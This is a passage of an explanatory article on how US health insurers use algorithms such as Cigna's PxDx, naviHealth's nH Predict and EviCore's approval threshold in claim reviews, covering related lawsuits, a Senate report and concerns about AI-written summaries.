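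In court, Cigna (2024) argued that the patients' plans did not prescribe any method for deciding medical necessity. Under the plans, procedures vary with the type of service. Cigna also argued that federal law requires a "full and fair review" only after a denial, and that none of the patients had identified a claim that PxDx denied wrongly. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. A lookup list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, a fixed procedure that a computer carries out, though it is far simpler than a system that learns from data.

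### If the rule is right, what would the file add?

If Cigna's list is medically sound and its directors do look at the information on each claim, the patient's file would add nothing for some services. When a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, whatever the patient's history, accurate codes for the test and the diagnosis are enough to decide the claim. A plan may even endorse this approach. Cigna's *Puerto Rico Indemnity Plan*, which covers none of the patients in the lawsuit, permits the medical director to rely on Cigna's coverage policies when deciding medical necessity.

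A director who knew the policy on vitamin D tests could look down a list of fifty claims with identical codes and approve all fifty denials without being careless. The patients would look the same on the screen because it leaves out the facts that distinguish them, such as van Terheyden's bone pain.

A diagnosis code is a short summary that somebody in a doctor's office chose for billing. It may be wrong, or it may describe a symptom when the doctor was looking for a disease, and the file would show either problem. A policy can also depend on facts that the codes do not contain, such as the eight weeks of physical therapy that Ben paid for himself. Nobody has published the list's error rate, so we don't know how often such facts would change a PxDx denial. If the list were right about 99% of the claims it rejected, 300,000 denials would include 3,000 mistakes, and a director who saw only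 the codes could not find them.

Cigna can reply that appeals exist to catch these mistakes, and that a doctor's office can supply better information more easily than a medical director can search for it. Relying on appeals is reasonable for small bills if people file them. But Cigna estimated, in a document that ProPublica saw, that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so for the rest no one would look beyond the codes.

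If the file adds nothing, it's also hard to see what the doctor adds, which weakens the defense. A director who sees the codes and the policy could notice a fault in the list, such as the omission of a diagnosis that the policy accepts. This check would be useful, but a doctor could do it better by examining the list once than by looking for its faults in 60,000 claims a month.

The disputed average of 1.2 seconds per case also affects whether Cigna's description of its directors' work is believable. Nobody can read two codes and a coverage policy in that time, although a director who knew the policy by heart might glance at the codes. If the real average was thirty seconds, the description is believable, even though the directors did not open the medical records.

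### The ruling of March 31, 2025

Several lawsuits followed the investigation. In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. Their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny claims automatically, "in batches of hundreds or thousands at a time". Six patients made two claims under ERISA, and some of them made a third under California law. Cigna asked the court to dismiss all three.

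Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on that request in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He dismissed the most direct claim, for payment of the denied benefits, because none of the six patients had identified a plan term entitling them to the service. One of them, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had quoted Cigna's coverage policy on ultrasound scans, but the judge answered that the policy is not the plan and does not necessarily match its terms.

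That point counted against Kisting-Leung, but it also weakens Cigna's position. If a coverage policy can differ from the plan, a denial that follows the policy may still withhold something the plan covers. The judge noted that patients can sometimes ask for their claims to be decided again under the right standard, but these patients had not asked for that.

The second claim was that Cigna had breached its duty to run the plans according to their terms. The plans say that medical necessity is determined "by a Medical Director". Cigna argued that it had complied because, by the patients' own account, doctors used PxDx to issue the denials. The judge said Cigna was reading the provision to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He held that this reading conflicted with the plain language of the plans, even under the most lenient standard for interpreting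 them. The claim therefore survived for three of the patients.

The third claim relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows people to sue over business practices that break another law, in this case the statute that reserves medical denials for licensed professionals. The judge again found the allegations sufficient. He added that a doctor who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on a request could not even provide oversight of the algorithm.

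Cigna argued that ERISA overrides this state claim. The judge disagreed because ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance. In his view, the California statute regulates insurance by changing which bargains insurers may offer, since Californians can no longer get a lower premium in return for accepting decisions by someone or something other than a licensed professional.

None of this establishes what Cigna's doctors did. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the law would then provide a remedy. Judge Drozd took the 1.2-second figure from the patients' complaint, which took it from ProPublica. He interpreted the plans as requiring more from a medical director than pressing a button, but he did not decide whether a director who looked at the codes and the policy, as Cigna describes, would have done enough.

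### Why three patients lost two of their claims

The judge did settle one factual question at this stage, in Cigna's favor. To sue over PxDx in federal court, a patient needs *standing*, which includes an injury traceable to the conduct they complain about. Cigna submitted a declaration from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, who said that PxDx had not denied the claims of Kisting-Leung, Cristina Thornhill or Amanda Bredlow. Because standing concerns the court's power to hear a case, the judge could consider this evidence and did not have to accept the complaint as true.

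Cigna gave a different explanation for each of the three. According to its records, it refused Kisting-Leung's two ultrasounds because her plan did not cover them, and it closed Thornhill's claim for a genetic test after requesting medical records and not receiving them. According to Bredlow's own complaint, Cigna refused her fertility treatment over a missing or invalid procedure code, and Cigna's records indicated that PxDx was not involved.

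Kessel also explained that after a PxDx denial, the patient and the doctor receive a separate letter listing the services, diagnosis codes and coverage policy. There were no such letters for these three patients. The patients' lawyers called her evidence speculative but offered none of their own. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California therefore found no genuine dispute and held that the three lacked standing for both claims that depended on PxDx. They had standing for the benefits claim, but it failed for the reason already given.

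The judge's reason was the lack of contrary evidence. The patients probably could not tell which of Cigna's processes had denied their claims, though the judge did not say so. They had alleged the use of PxDx only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party suspects but does not know firsthand. To a patient, a denial issued without individual review may look the same as an ordinary one, a letter about a bill that Cigna will not pay, and the records that distinguish the two belong to Cigna.

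Even a letter that mentions PxDx may not help the patient much. Randall Rentsch received one in 2016 but said he learned how Cigna used the system only from the 2023 article. The judge held that the letter should have alerted him in time to bring his California claim, so that claim was too late. For the breach-of-duty claim, the law required actual knowledge, which the mention in the letter did not prove. It was also unclear what PxDx had refused, because Rentsch complained about injections for a pinched nerve, while Cigna admits using PxDx only on one of his claims, for drug and other laboratory tests.

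### The proposed class and the Snyder case

The patients chose not to amend their complaint again, and the surviving claims moved on to the exchange of evidence. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as plaintiffs. Dababneh's claim, like van Terheyden's, was for a vitamin D test. By then, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses under oath.

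On October 30, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people, as Hoff (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. They argued that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case. Few people would sue alone over bills of a few hundred dollars. The parties had proposed January 11, 2027, as the deadline for Cigna's opposition, and an earlier order scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027.

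In a class action, the members' claims must have enough in common for a court to decide them together. The plaintiffs say theirs do, because Cigna applied the same process to everyone and the wrong was the lack of review. In its part of the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, Cigna emphasizes that the claims differ, since each service has its own coverage policy, some patients appealed and others did not, and some never owed anything. Cigna has won with a similar argument before. According to Becker's *Cigna beats class-action bid alleging it overcharged for medical equipment*, a judge in an older suit refused to certify a class because Cigna's conduct might have been permissible toward some members and not others.

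The outcome may depend on what the court regards as the injury. If the injury is that no doctor made a decision, the court can examine the process once for everyone. If it is the refusal of medically necessary care, somebody would have to consider the facts of up to 3 million individual cases.

A parallel case, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, has been before a federal court in Connecticut since November 2023. It is also a proposed class action and makes similar allegations about PxDx under ERISA and state unfair competition law. Lawyers in the two cases use the same search terms and search the documents of the same Cigna employees. They have also agreed to question each Cigna witness only once for both cases. The last of the company's official representatives was due to testify from October 13 to 15, 2026. The California plaintiffs had told the court they would seek evidence on why Cigna adopted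 PxDx, how many medical denials it produced and how much money the company gained from them.

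## Predictions that become targets for the people who review

A reviewer can read a patient's file carefully and still have little freedom to act on it if the insurer judges its staff by how closely each patient's length of care matches a forecast. Former employees say this happened at naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for several Medicare Advantage insurers.

Patients often can't go straight home from the hospital after a stroke or a broken hip. Medicare can pay for them to stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy, typically for up to 100 days. Some facilities used to keep patients longer than necessary because they earned money for each day, so insurers had good reason to check. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020 for about $2.5 billion. It has since renamed the company Home & Community Care, according to Becker's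 *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

Much of what outsiders know about nH Predict, naviHealth's forecasting tool, comes from *Finalist* (Ross and Herman, 2023), a collection of four articles written for the health news site STAT. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and other medical problems. The case manager also records everyday abilities, such as how much trouble the patient has eating with a spoon and how much help they need to get to the toilet.

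The tool then finds similar past patients in a database and uses what happened to them to produce a report estimating the patient's length of stay, the amount of therapy and the help the patient will need at home. MedCity News (2018) reported that the database held four million records, which naviHealth had been collecting since the mid-1990s. By 2023 the database covered six million patients.

Such an estimate describes a group. If similar patients stayed 17 days on average, some may have left after 10 days and others after 30. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician, told STAT that the neediest patients would suffer if insurers relied on the average, and that nobody can know at admission what will happen later.

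The database also records when people left, which is not always when they were ready to leave. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that people leave nursing homes early because they can't afford to stay or have poor insurance. NaviHealth said its data include other Medicare Advantage members, so some of the past stays may have ended because an insurer stopped paying, and the tool would treat them as examples of how long such patients need to stay.

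Several former employees nevertheless found the tool helpful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs. An early estimate gives a family time to install a ramp or arrange help at home. The employees objected to how managers used the tool.

### How the estimate reaches the people who decide

UnitedHealth Group describes the process in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Case managers, whom the company calls care coordinators, use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. At each review, the coordinator collects documents from the nursing home and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Only a medical director can deny coverage. About 1,500 coordinators handle continuing stays, and the company has about 122 medical directors for all its work.

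Even on this account, the forecast affects when somebody asks whether the patient should leave. Ross and Herman report that naviHealth went further and told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date the tool projected. One training document covered what to do if a nurse argued that it was unsafe for a patient to leave. The coordinator was to explain that the forecast already allowed for the severity of the illness, and the document included the question, "Why would this patient be any different?"

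NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. Asking how a patient differs from others is reasonable if a good answer can change the decision. But Medicare's criteria concern the care a patient needs now, and a patient can meet them without differing from others.

In at least one case, the estimate did more than help a family plan, because a medical director also used it in reviewing coverage. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, had a predicted stay of 16.6 days in 2019. A naviHealth medical director cited that number in concluding that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. According to her notes, she could not dress herself or use the bathroom without help. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The case predates UnitedHealth's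 purchase of naviHealth, so it is weak evidence of how medical directors work now.

### The 1% target

In November 2023, Ross and Herman reported on internal documents that set targets for coordinators. In 2022, naviHealth expected coordinators to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days nH Predict had projected. For 2023, it lowered the limit to less than 1%. The limit applied to a coordinator's patients taken together, so if the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days.

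Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for failing to meet performance goals that included the length-of-stay target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so it is unclear whether she would have been fired for missing the target alone.

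UnitedHealth rejected the claim that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. A naviHealth spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. If a coordinator missed it, supervisors would look into the reasons. The target was evidently not an absolute limit, since stays for one group of coordinators whose results STAT saw met it early in 2023 and exceeded it by the summer.

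### A patient who needs 27 days

Suppose nH Predict forecasts a 17-day stay for Clara, who has broken her shoulder. On day 17 she still can't dress or get to the toilet alone, and she will need 27 days in all. The table shows how many days beyond the forecast her coordinator could allow across all patients if each had a predicted stay of 17 days.

| Patients counted | Days predicted in total | Extra days under a 3% limit | Extra days under a 1% limit |
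|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 170 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| 27 | 459 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 3,400 | 102 | 34 |

One coordinator interviewed by STAT had 27 patients at the time. With that caseload, if everyone else left on schedule, Clara's ten extra days would have fit within the 2022 limit but been more than twice the 2023 limit. Over a longer period with 200 patients, that 2023 limit would leave room for only three patients like Clara.

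The coordinator can also offset a longer stay if other patients leave early. The 2023 target counted short stays, including those of patients who quickly returned to the hospital. If one of Clara's neighbors goes back to the hospital on day 7 of a predicted 17-day stay, that frees the ten days Clara needs and improves the coordinator's figures.

Chance also has a large effect with so few patients. Suppose the tool is right on average, but individual stays vary around its estimate with a standard deviation of, for illustration, eight days. The average for *n* patients then has a standard deviation of 8/√*n* days by chance. For 27 patients, that is about 1.5 days, or 9% of the predicted stay. A coordinator who gave every patient exactly the right amount of care would exceed the 1% limit almost half the time with 27 patients, and nearly two times in five with 200. The standard deviation falls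 to 1% of the predicted stay only with about 2,200 patients.

A company-wide target of 1% could therefore be a sensible way to notice forecasts drifting away from what patients needed. But the documents included the target among an individual case manager's goals, and across one person's caseload it mostly measures luck and how hard the case manager pushes patients to leave.

On day 17, Clara's coordinator may read every page of her notes and know that she isn't ready. According to UnitedHealth, the coordinator can approve more days without asking a doctor, but that will count against the target. The coordinator can instead refer the case to a medical director and recommend a denial, or look for a way to get Clara home on time. Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man who couldn't climb his stairs after knee surgery. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and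 down on his bottom. Lynch said Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay in his case, so the manager may have been right about coverage.

### What the Senate investigators found

*Refusal of Recovery* (October 2024) is a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60% of people in Medicare Advantage. The report's main figures cover requests for approval before the start of *post-acute care*, the care patients receive in nursing homes and other facilities after leaving the hospital. They therefore don't measure how often insurers ended stays like Clara's.

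In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS each refused requests for post-acute care at about three times their overall refusal rate. Humana refused them at more than 16 times its overall rate. Post-acute care is expensive and its necessity is often debatable, so these ratios do not show that the refusals were wrong.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating parts of the process. In early 2021 it tested a model that helped decide requests. According to minutes of an internal meeting, reviews became faster and denials increased. The minutes attributed the increase to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". If that explanation was right, the model helped reviewers notice relevant facts, but the minutes alone are not enough to establish that it was.

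The staff also found a UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 in which a coordinator used nH Predict to determine the best type of care for a patient still in the hospital. UnitedHealth says its medical directors have never relied on the tool to deny requests for such care, and that coordinators stopped using it for those requests in May 2023.

At CVS, the denial rate stayed fairly stable, but the number of post-acute requests that needed approval rose 57.5% while enrollment grew about 40%. CVS calculated that denying requests for inpatient facilities had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. It also tested a model to maximize approvals and found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases the company thought it should deny. In April 2021, CVS introduced an AI program to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. It first expected the program to save about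 $4 million a year. Within seven months, it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years.

Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive kind of post-acute care, rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. Humana had trained reviewers on how to evaluate these requests and explain denials. It had also relaxed some requirements during the pandemic, so part of the increase may reflect a return to normal. The staff found no evidence of how much Humana used predictive technology to deny requests.

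The documents show that insurers knew how much money denials saved. The rise at UnitedHealthcare is large enough to need an explanation, but the documents do not isolate the effect of nH Predict. The subcommittee called the data troubling whether software or human discretion had produced it, and recommended that CMS strengthen its rules to keep predictions from unduly influencing reviewers. A later press release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, announced that two senators had asked the same insurers for more records after the health department's inspector general reported on such denials.

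### The lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana

In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" also comes from the complaint, and the figure is based on appeals, not on a test of the tool.

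Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on many questions about these plans. The court could not decide, for example, whether a patient had been entitled to more care. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. To decide them, the court only has to compare UnitedHealth's conduct with its plan documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

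UnitedHealth says the remaining question is whether nH Predict made decisions in place of medical professionals. If UnitedHealth is right, evidence that a doctor considered each case would be a strong defense, even if the staff who prepared the cases were under pressure to meet a target. But the provision the plaintiffs quote also says staff and physicians decide "based on the appropriateness of care and services and existence of coverage". A decision made to meet a length-of-stay target might violate that part of the provision, even if a qualified person made it. The court has not ruled on this.

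The parties have argued at length about which documents UnitedHealth must hand over. The company wanted discovery to address first whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, and broader questions later. A magistrate judge refused in September 2025 because splitting discovery would cause delay and duplication, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

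The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, granted much of what the plaintiffs requested. UnitedHealth must produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' judgment, the savings on post-acute care it expected from buying naviHealth, and its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool. It must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. These records go back to November 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare incentives before and after UnitedHealth began using the tool in July 2019.

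The judge did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the tool's source code or underlying data. The code would not show how supervisors used the estimates, so its absence matters little to a claim about targets. The data would be more useful because they could show whether the forecasts themselves were too short.

By the autumn of 2026, the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could represent a class. In May, an *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification. In July, the plaintiffs asked to replace one plaintiff, William Hull, with the executors of his estate. In August, the two sides were disputing whether UnitedHealth could add a *filed-rate defense*, which generally prevents customers from suing over a price that regulators have accepted. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that UnitedHealth waited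 too long. One of the plaintiffs' proposed measures of damages is the amount members overpaid for their insurance.

Humana faces a parallel class action, filed in Kentucky in December 2023, over its use of nH Predict. The families involved include that of Susan Hagood, who was 80 when she went into the hospital in late 2022. According to her son, Humana refused her doctors' request for a long-term acute care hospital, paid for a nursing home instead, and stopped paying after two weeks. Humana says that only physician medical directors issue denials, and that it bases coverage decisions on patients' needs, clinicians' judgment and Medicare's guidelines. The company was still defending the suit in 2026, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. Judge Tunheim's ruling doesn't bind the Kentucky court, but the plaintiffs there can cite it.

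### What would test UnitedHealth's answer

UnitedHealth has consistently said that nH Predict informs care planning and does not make coverage decisions. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the tool's predictions of length of stay "are estimates only".

The company could be right about who makes the decision even if the forecast strongly influences it. Comparing the date nH Predict predicted with the date coverage ended, even for many patients, would not be enough to show that influence, because a good forecast would often be close to the actual date anyway. And if coordinators schedule reviews around the predicted date, more denials will happen then even if the medical directors ignore the forecast.

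A better test would compare patients whose condition was similar on the day of review but whose forecasts differed. If two patients on day 17 both need help to dress and walk, and one had a forecast of 17 days and the other of 24, the forecast should not affect whether either still needs skilled care. If medical directors regularly denied patients like the first while coordinators approved patients like the second, the forecast would be influencing the result.

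If stays moved closer to the forecasts when the target limit fell from 3% to 1%, even though patients were no healthier when they left, that would support the former employees' account. The personnel records could show whether supervisors accepted long stays that had a good medical reason, as naviHealth says, or disciplined the coordinators anyway.

The accuracy of the forecasts would prove little. If payment stops on day 17 and Clara goes home because she can't afford to stay, the records will show a correct prediction.

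### Why this is harder to detect than batch sign-off

With Cigna's PxDx, the number of denials per doctor was a reason for suspicion. In Clara's case, a log might show that her coordinator opened the notes, called the nursing home and spent half an hour on the review, and that a medical director then read the file for ten minutes. The letter would cite Medicare's criteria. A *capacity test*, which compares the number of decisions a reviewer signed with the number they had time to assess, would not reveal a problem.

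Reading Clara's file might not help much either. Anyone who opened Ben's notes could see that the insurer had missed eight weeks of therapy. But whether Clara still needs daily skilled care on day 17 is a matter of judgment, and an auditor might find the denial defensible. The target's influence would appear only across many patients, as a tendency to resolve doubtful cases in favor of the predicted date.

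Some of the cases STAT reported may also have involved files that doctors did not fully read. In 2021, naviHealth coordinators complained that medical directors were ending coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one of the doctors "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A naviHealth manager said the company was unaware of the complaints and trained its doctors to read all the documents. If the supervisor was right, the same patients may have been affected by both an unread file and a target, and no one could tell from the dates their stays ended which was responsible.

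An auditor looking for the pattern also needs the forecasts, which patients may never see. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who represents people on Medicare, told STAT that she often found the nH Predict report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth said it routinely shares the findings, if not the report itself, with doctors and patients.

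## Who chooses the cases and the evidence that a reviewer sees

NaviHealth's target put pressure on coordinators who could read the whole file. An insurer can also influence a decision before the reviewer starts. Software sorts the requests into those it approves and those that need a closer look. A nurse or a program then summarizes the file, and the reviewer may also receive a draft reason for refusing. This preparation can largely settle the decision, even if a doctor carefully considers everything on the screen.

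### What "AI never denies" leaves out

In July 2026, UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether patients get approval for care, according to TechTarget. Aetna made a narrower claim in 2024, telling ProPublica that it never automates denials based on medical necessity but does automate some approvals.

Stacie Sutter, the billing executive, has objected that both statements leave out how the software sorts requests. She adds that doctors now see only the requests the software would not approve, rather than a random sample. She says she isn't accusing the doctors of bias, but a doctor who knows how requests reach the queue might well open each file expecting to find a problem.

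Automatic approval is mostly good for patients. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), and many of those requests probably never needed a doctor's attention. Sutter's company is working with an insurer on radiology requests that neither side handles manually, and she says answers come back within an hour. The harder question is who decides how certain the software must be before it approves a request, and why.

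### EviCore's adjustable threshold

EviCore, owned by Cigna, reviews requests for more than 100 insurers, including UnitedHealthcare and Aetna. In an October 2024 investigation, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that an algorithm first estimates how likely a request is to be approved. If the estimate is high enough, EviCore approves the request automatically. Otherwise, nurses and doctors compare the request with the company's guidelines, and only a doctor can issue a final denial.

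Five former employees said EviCore could adjust the score a request needed to avoid review, a setting some insiders called "the dial". The company could send every request that scored below 95% to its reviewers if it wanted more denials, or lower the threshold to 75% if it wanted fewer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that EviCore receives 1,000 requests for scans. Of these, 500 score at least 95%, 300 between 75% and 95%, and 200 lower. If doctors reviewed them all, they would deny 10 in the top group, 45 in the middle and 80 in the bottom.

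| | Threshold of 75% | Threshold of 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that go to reviewers | 200 | 500 |
| Denials, all signed by a doctor | 80 | 125 |
| Denials as a share of all requests | 8% | 12.5% |
| Denials as a share of reviewed requests | 40% | 25% |
| Minutes per request with the same staff | 4 | 1.6 |

Raising the threshold produces 45 more denials, an increase of 56%, although no doctor has become stricter and no guideline has changed. A doctor signs each of the 125 denials and may have read every file. An auditor who looked only at the reviewers' decisions might conclude that they had become more lenient, because they now deny a smaller share of what they review.

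The four-minute figure in the last row comes from Gail Miller, a physician who worked at EviCore for nine months starting in 2018. She said her supervisor required her to decide at least 15 cases an hour. At that pace, 200 requests take about 13 hours. If the company raises the threshold without adding staff, reviewers have to decide 500 in the same time.

The additional denials are not necessarily wrong. A former EviCore account executive said people can notice gray areas that an algorithm misses, which fairly describes the purpose of individual review. But laws that require a doctor for every denial are based on the assumption that the doctor protects the patient. If a patient's request scores 85%, her scan is approved automatically at the lower threshold, but at the higher one it goes to a review that can only delay or prevent it.

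EviCore says the most common reason it denies requests is that the patient's doctor left out necessary information. If so, the threshold matters even more, because at the lower setting the company would have approved some of those incomplete requests.

Sending a request to a reviewer can also matter a great deal when experts disagree. In late 2021, EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheterization for Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder in Ohio who was short of breath. He died of cardiac arrest the following March. ProPublica asked four cardiology experts about his case. Three considered the procedure appropriate, and one would have started with the cheaper stress test that EviCore did approve. ProPublica does not report how the algorithm scored his requests, so we can't tell how the threshold affected them, but his case shows that reviewers may refuse a procedure when specialists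 disagree about whether it should be done.

The former employees said EviCore adjusted the threshold for business reasons. It sent more requests to review, sometimes without telling insurers, when it was not saving them enough money to justify its contracts. It sent fewer when doctors or employers complained about denials. One former employee said Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which sent more cases to reviewers. Aetna did not directly address this, and Cigna did not answer questions about it.

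A Cigna spokesperson, speaking for EviCore, said that EviCore uses algorithms only to speed up the approval of appropriate care. This does not contradict the former employees, because a higher threshold means that the algorithm speeds up fewer approvals. The spokesperson also said that the teams who develop the algorithms work separately from the reviewers. That separation may protect reviewers from pressure, but the threshold still affects which cases they see, even if they don't know where it is set.

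Most of ProPublica's sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't see the threshold or how often it changed. In Arkansas, which requires companies to publish denial rates, EviCore had refused almost 20% of requests in full or in part since 2021, compared with about 7% for Medicare Advantage plans in 2022. But insurers hire EviCore for specialized and expensive procedures, so its rate would probably be higher even if the threshold never changed.

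Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standard. He was more troubled by contracts that pay EviCore for reducing spending. Under some, EviCore takes responsibility for an insurer's costs for a type of care and keeps some or all of the savings.

### Nurses' notes at Aetna

As commissioner, Jones had investigated an earlier case in which a doctor relied on other people's accounts of the file. CNN (2018) reported that Jay Ken Iinuma, Aetna's medical director for Southern California from 2012 to 2015, testified under oath in October 2016 that he had never looked at patients' records before approving or denying care. Nurses reviewed the records and made recommendations to him, and he said this was how Aetna had trained him. About once a month, he might phone a nurse for more details.

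Iinuma was testifying in a lawsuit by Gillen Washington, who needed regular infusions for a serious immune deficiency. In 2014, Aetna declined to approve more infusions without current blood work. Washington went without treatment, grew sicker and ended up in intensive care with a collapsed lung. Iinuma said he had not read Washington's records and knew almost nothing about his disorder.

Aetna first responded that it trains its medical directors to review all available information, including medical records. It later said Iinuma's comments had been "taken out of context" and released a new sworn statement from him, according to AJMC's *Connecticut, Colorado, and Washington Join California in Aetna Probe* (2018). In the statement, Iinuma said he had misunderstood the question and had looked at the relevant portions of patients' records, though not the entire records.

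It is hard to choose between Iinuma's two sworn accounts. There is reason to be cautious about the second, because he gave it after the first had caused a scandal, and Aetna published it. But a witness can easily misunderstand a question about "records", and a doctor doesn't need to read every page to assess a case. Even if the second account is true, somebody had to decide which parts of the records were relevant, and Iinuma said he relied on nurses' summaries.

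A summary might have been enough for a doctor to judge the reason Aetna gave Washington. His blood work was out of date, and his own doctor had told him more than once to come in for the test. A nurse could report that accurately in one line. But whether it was safe to interrupt his treatment in the meantime was a medical question, and a doctor who knew little about the disorder and had not read the file was unlikely to think of it.

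### When software writes the summary and the reason

Software can now do much of what the nurses did for Iinuma. Genzeon, a vendor in Medicare's WISeR pilot, uses AI to summarize clinical records, compare them with guidelines and sort cases by complexity, according to TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model*. Genzeon says human oversight keeps the process accurate and prevents inappropriate denials.

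The material may already be a summary when it reaches the insurer. Insurers usually can't see a patient's medical records directly, so they depend on what the doctor's office sends. Stanford Health Policy notes that staff without clinical training often prepare this material. The office could omit Ben's eight weeks of physical therapy, or the insurer's software could omit them when it summarizes the request. AI can also help, for example by warning the office when the therapy notes are missing.

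Mello and colleagues worry that a summary can give a reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. When they assessed AI tools at Stanford's hospitals, they also found that some staff who prepare insurance requests had a very limited understanding of how generative AI works and where it fails. They suggest that insurers' claims staff, who work under extreme time pressure, may also have trouble noticing its errors.

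A reviewer is much more likely to catch a false statement in a summary than an omission. If the summary lists a surgery, Dr. Lin can look for it in Ben's notes, but nothing on the screen would prompt her to look for therapy that the summary left out. She would have to read the notes herself, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Omissions are also more likely to hurt the patient than help, because the patient's doctor has to show that the request meets the insurer's criteria.

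The most useful measurement would therefore be how often a summary omits a fact that would have changed the decision. A general accuracy score could be misleading. If the summary included 49 of the 50 relevant facts in Ben's file, it would be 98% complete, but Dr. Lin would still deny the scan if the missing fact was the therapy.

Insurers have published little that would help estimate such a rate. Michelle Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers complain of unfair criticism but haven't shared the information that would support their claims about AI's benefits. Some may not have that information, since Mello and colleagues report that many insurers do not document their models' accuracy. They also report that one large insurer had adopted 1,000 AI tools, too many to oversee meaningfully.

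Errors can also affect what the software learns. Mello and colleagues warn that some models learn from the outputs users accept, so if Dr. Lin accepts a summary that omits Ben's therapy, the software may learn to produce similar summaries. Models that learn from an insurer's past decisions can repeat its past mistakes. Mello told KFF Health News that AI could "replicate a bad human system", although her team also found benefits.

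When software also drafts the denial, Dr. Lin can agree just by signing it, but to disagree she has to find out what is wrong with the draft and perhaps explain why she departed from it. The draft may also seem better supported than it is. If it states that Ben has not completed six weeks of therapy, and the summary beside it lists no therapy, the two appear to confirm each other. But if the same software produced both from the same incomplete data, both contain the same error.

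Insurers may eventually automate more of the dispute. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries describe software that could write requests, approve or deny them, appeal denials and review the appeals. The newsletter acknowledges that a patent does not show that a company uses the technology.

Mello and colleagues propose that insurers should have to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the more complex ones without an AI-written summary or AI recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time. The proposal directly addresses the problem of omissions, but an attestation is just another signed statement, so a regulator would still have to check what the software showed the reviewers.

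### WISeR: from the vendor's software to a clinician

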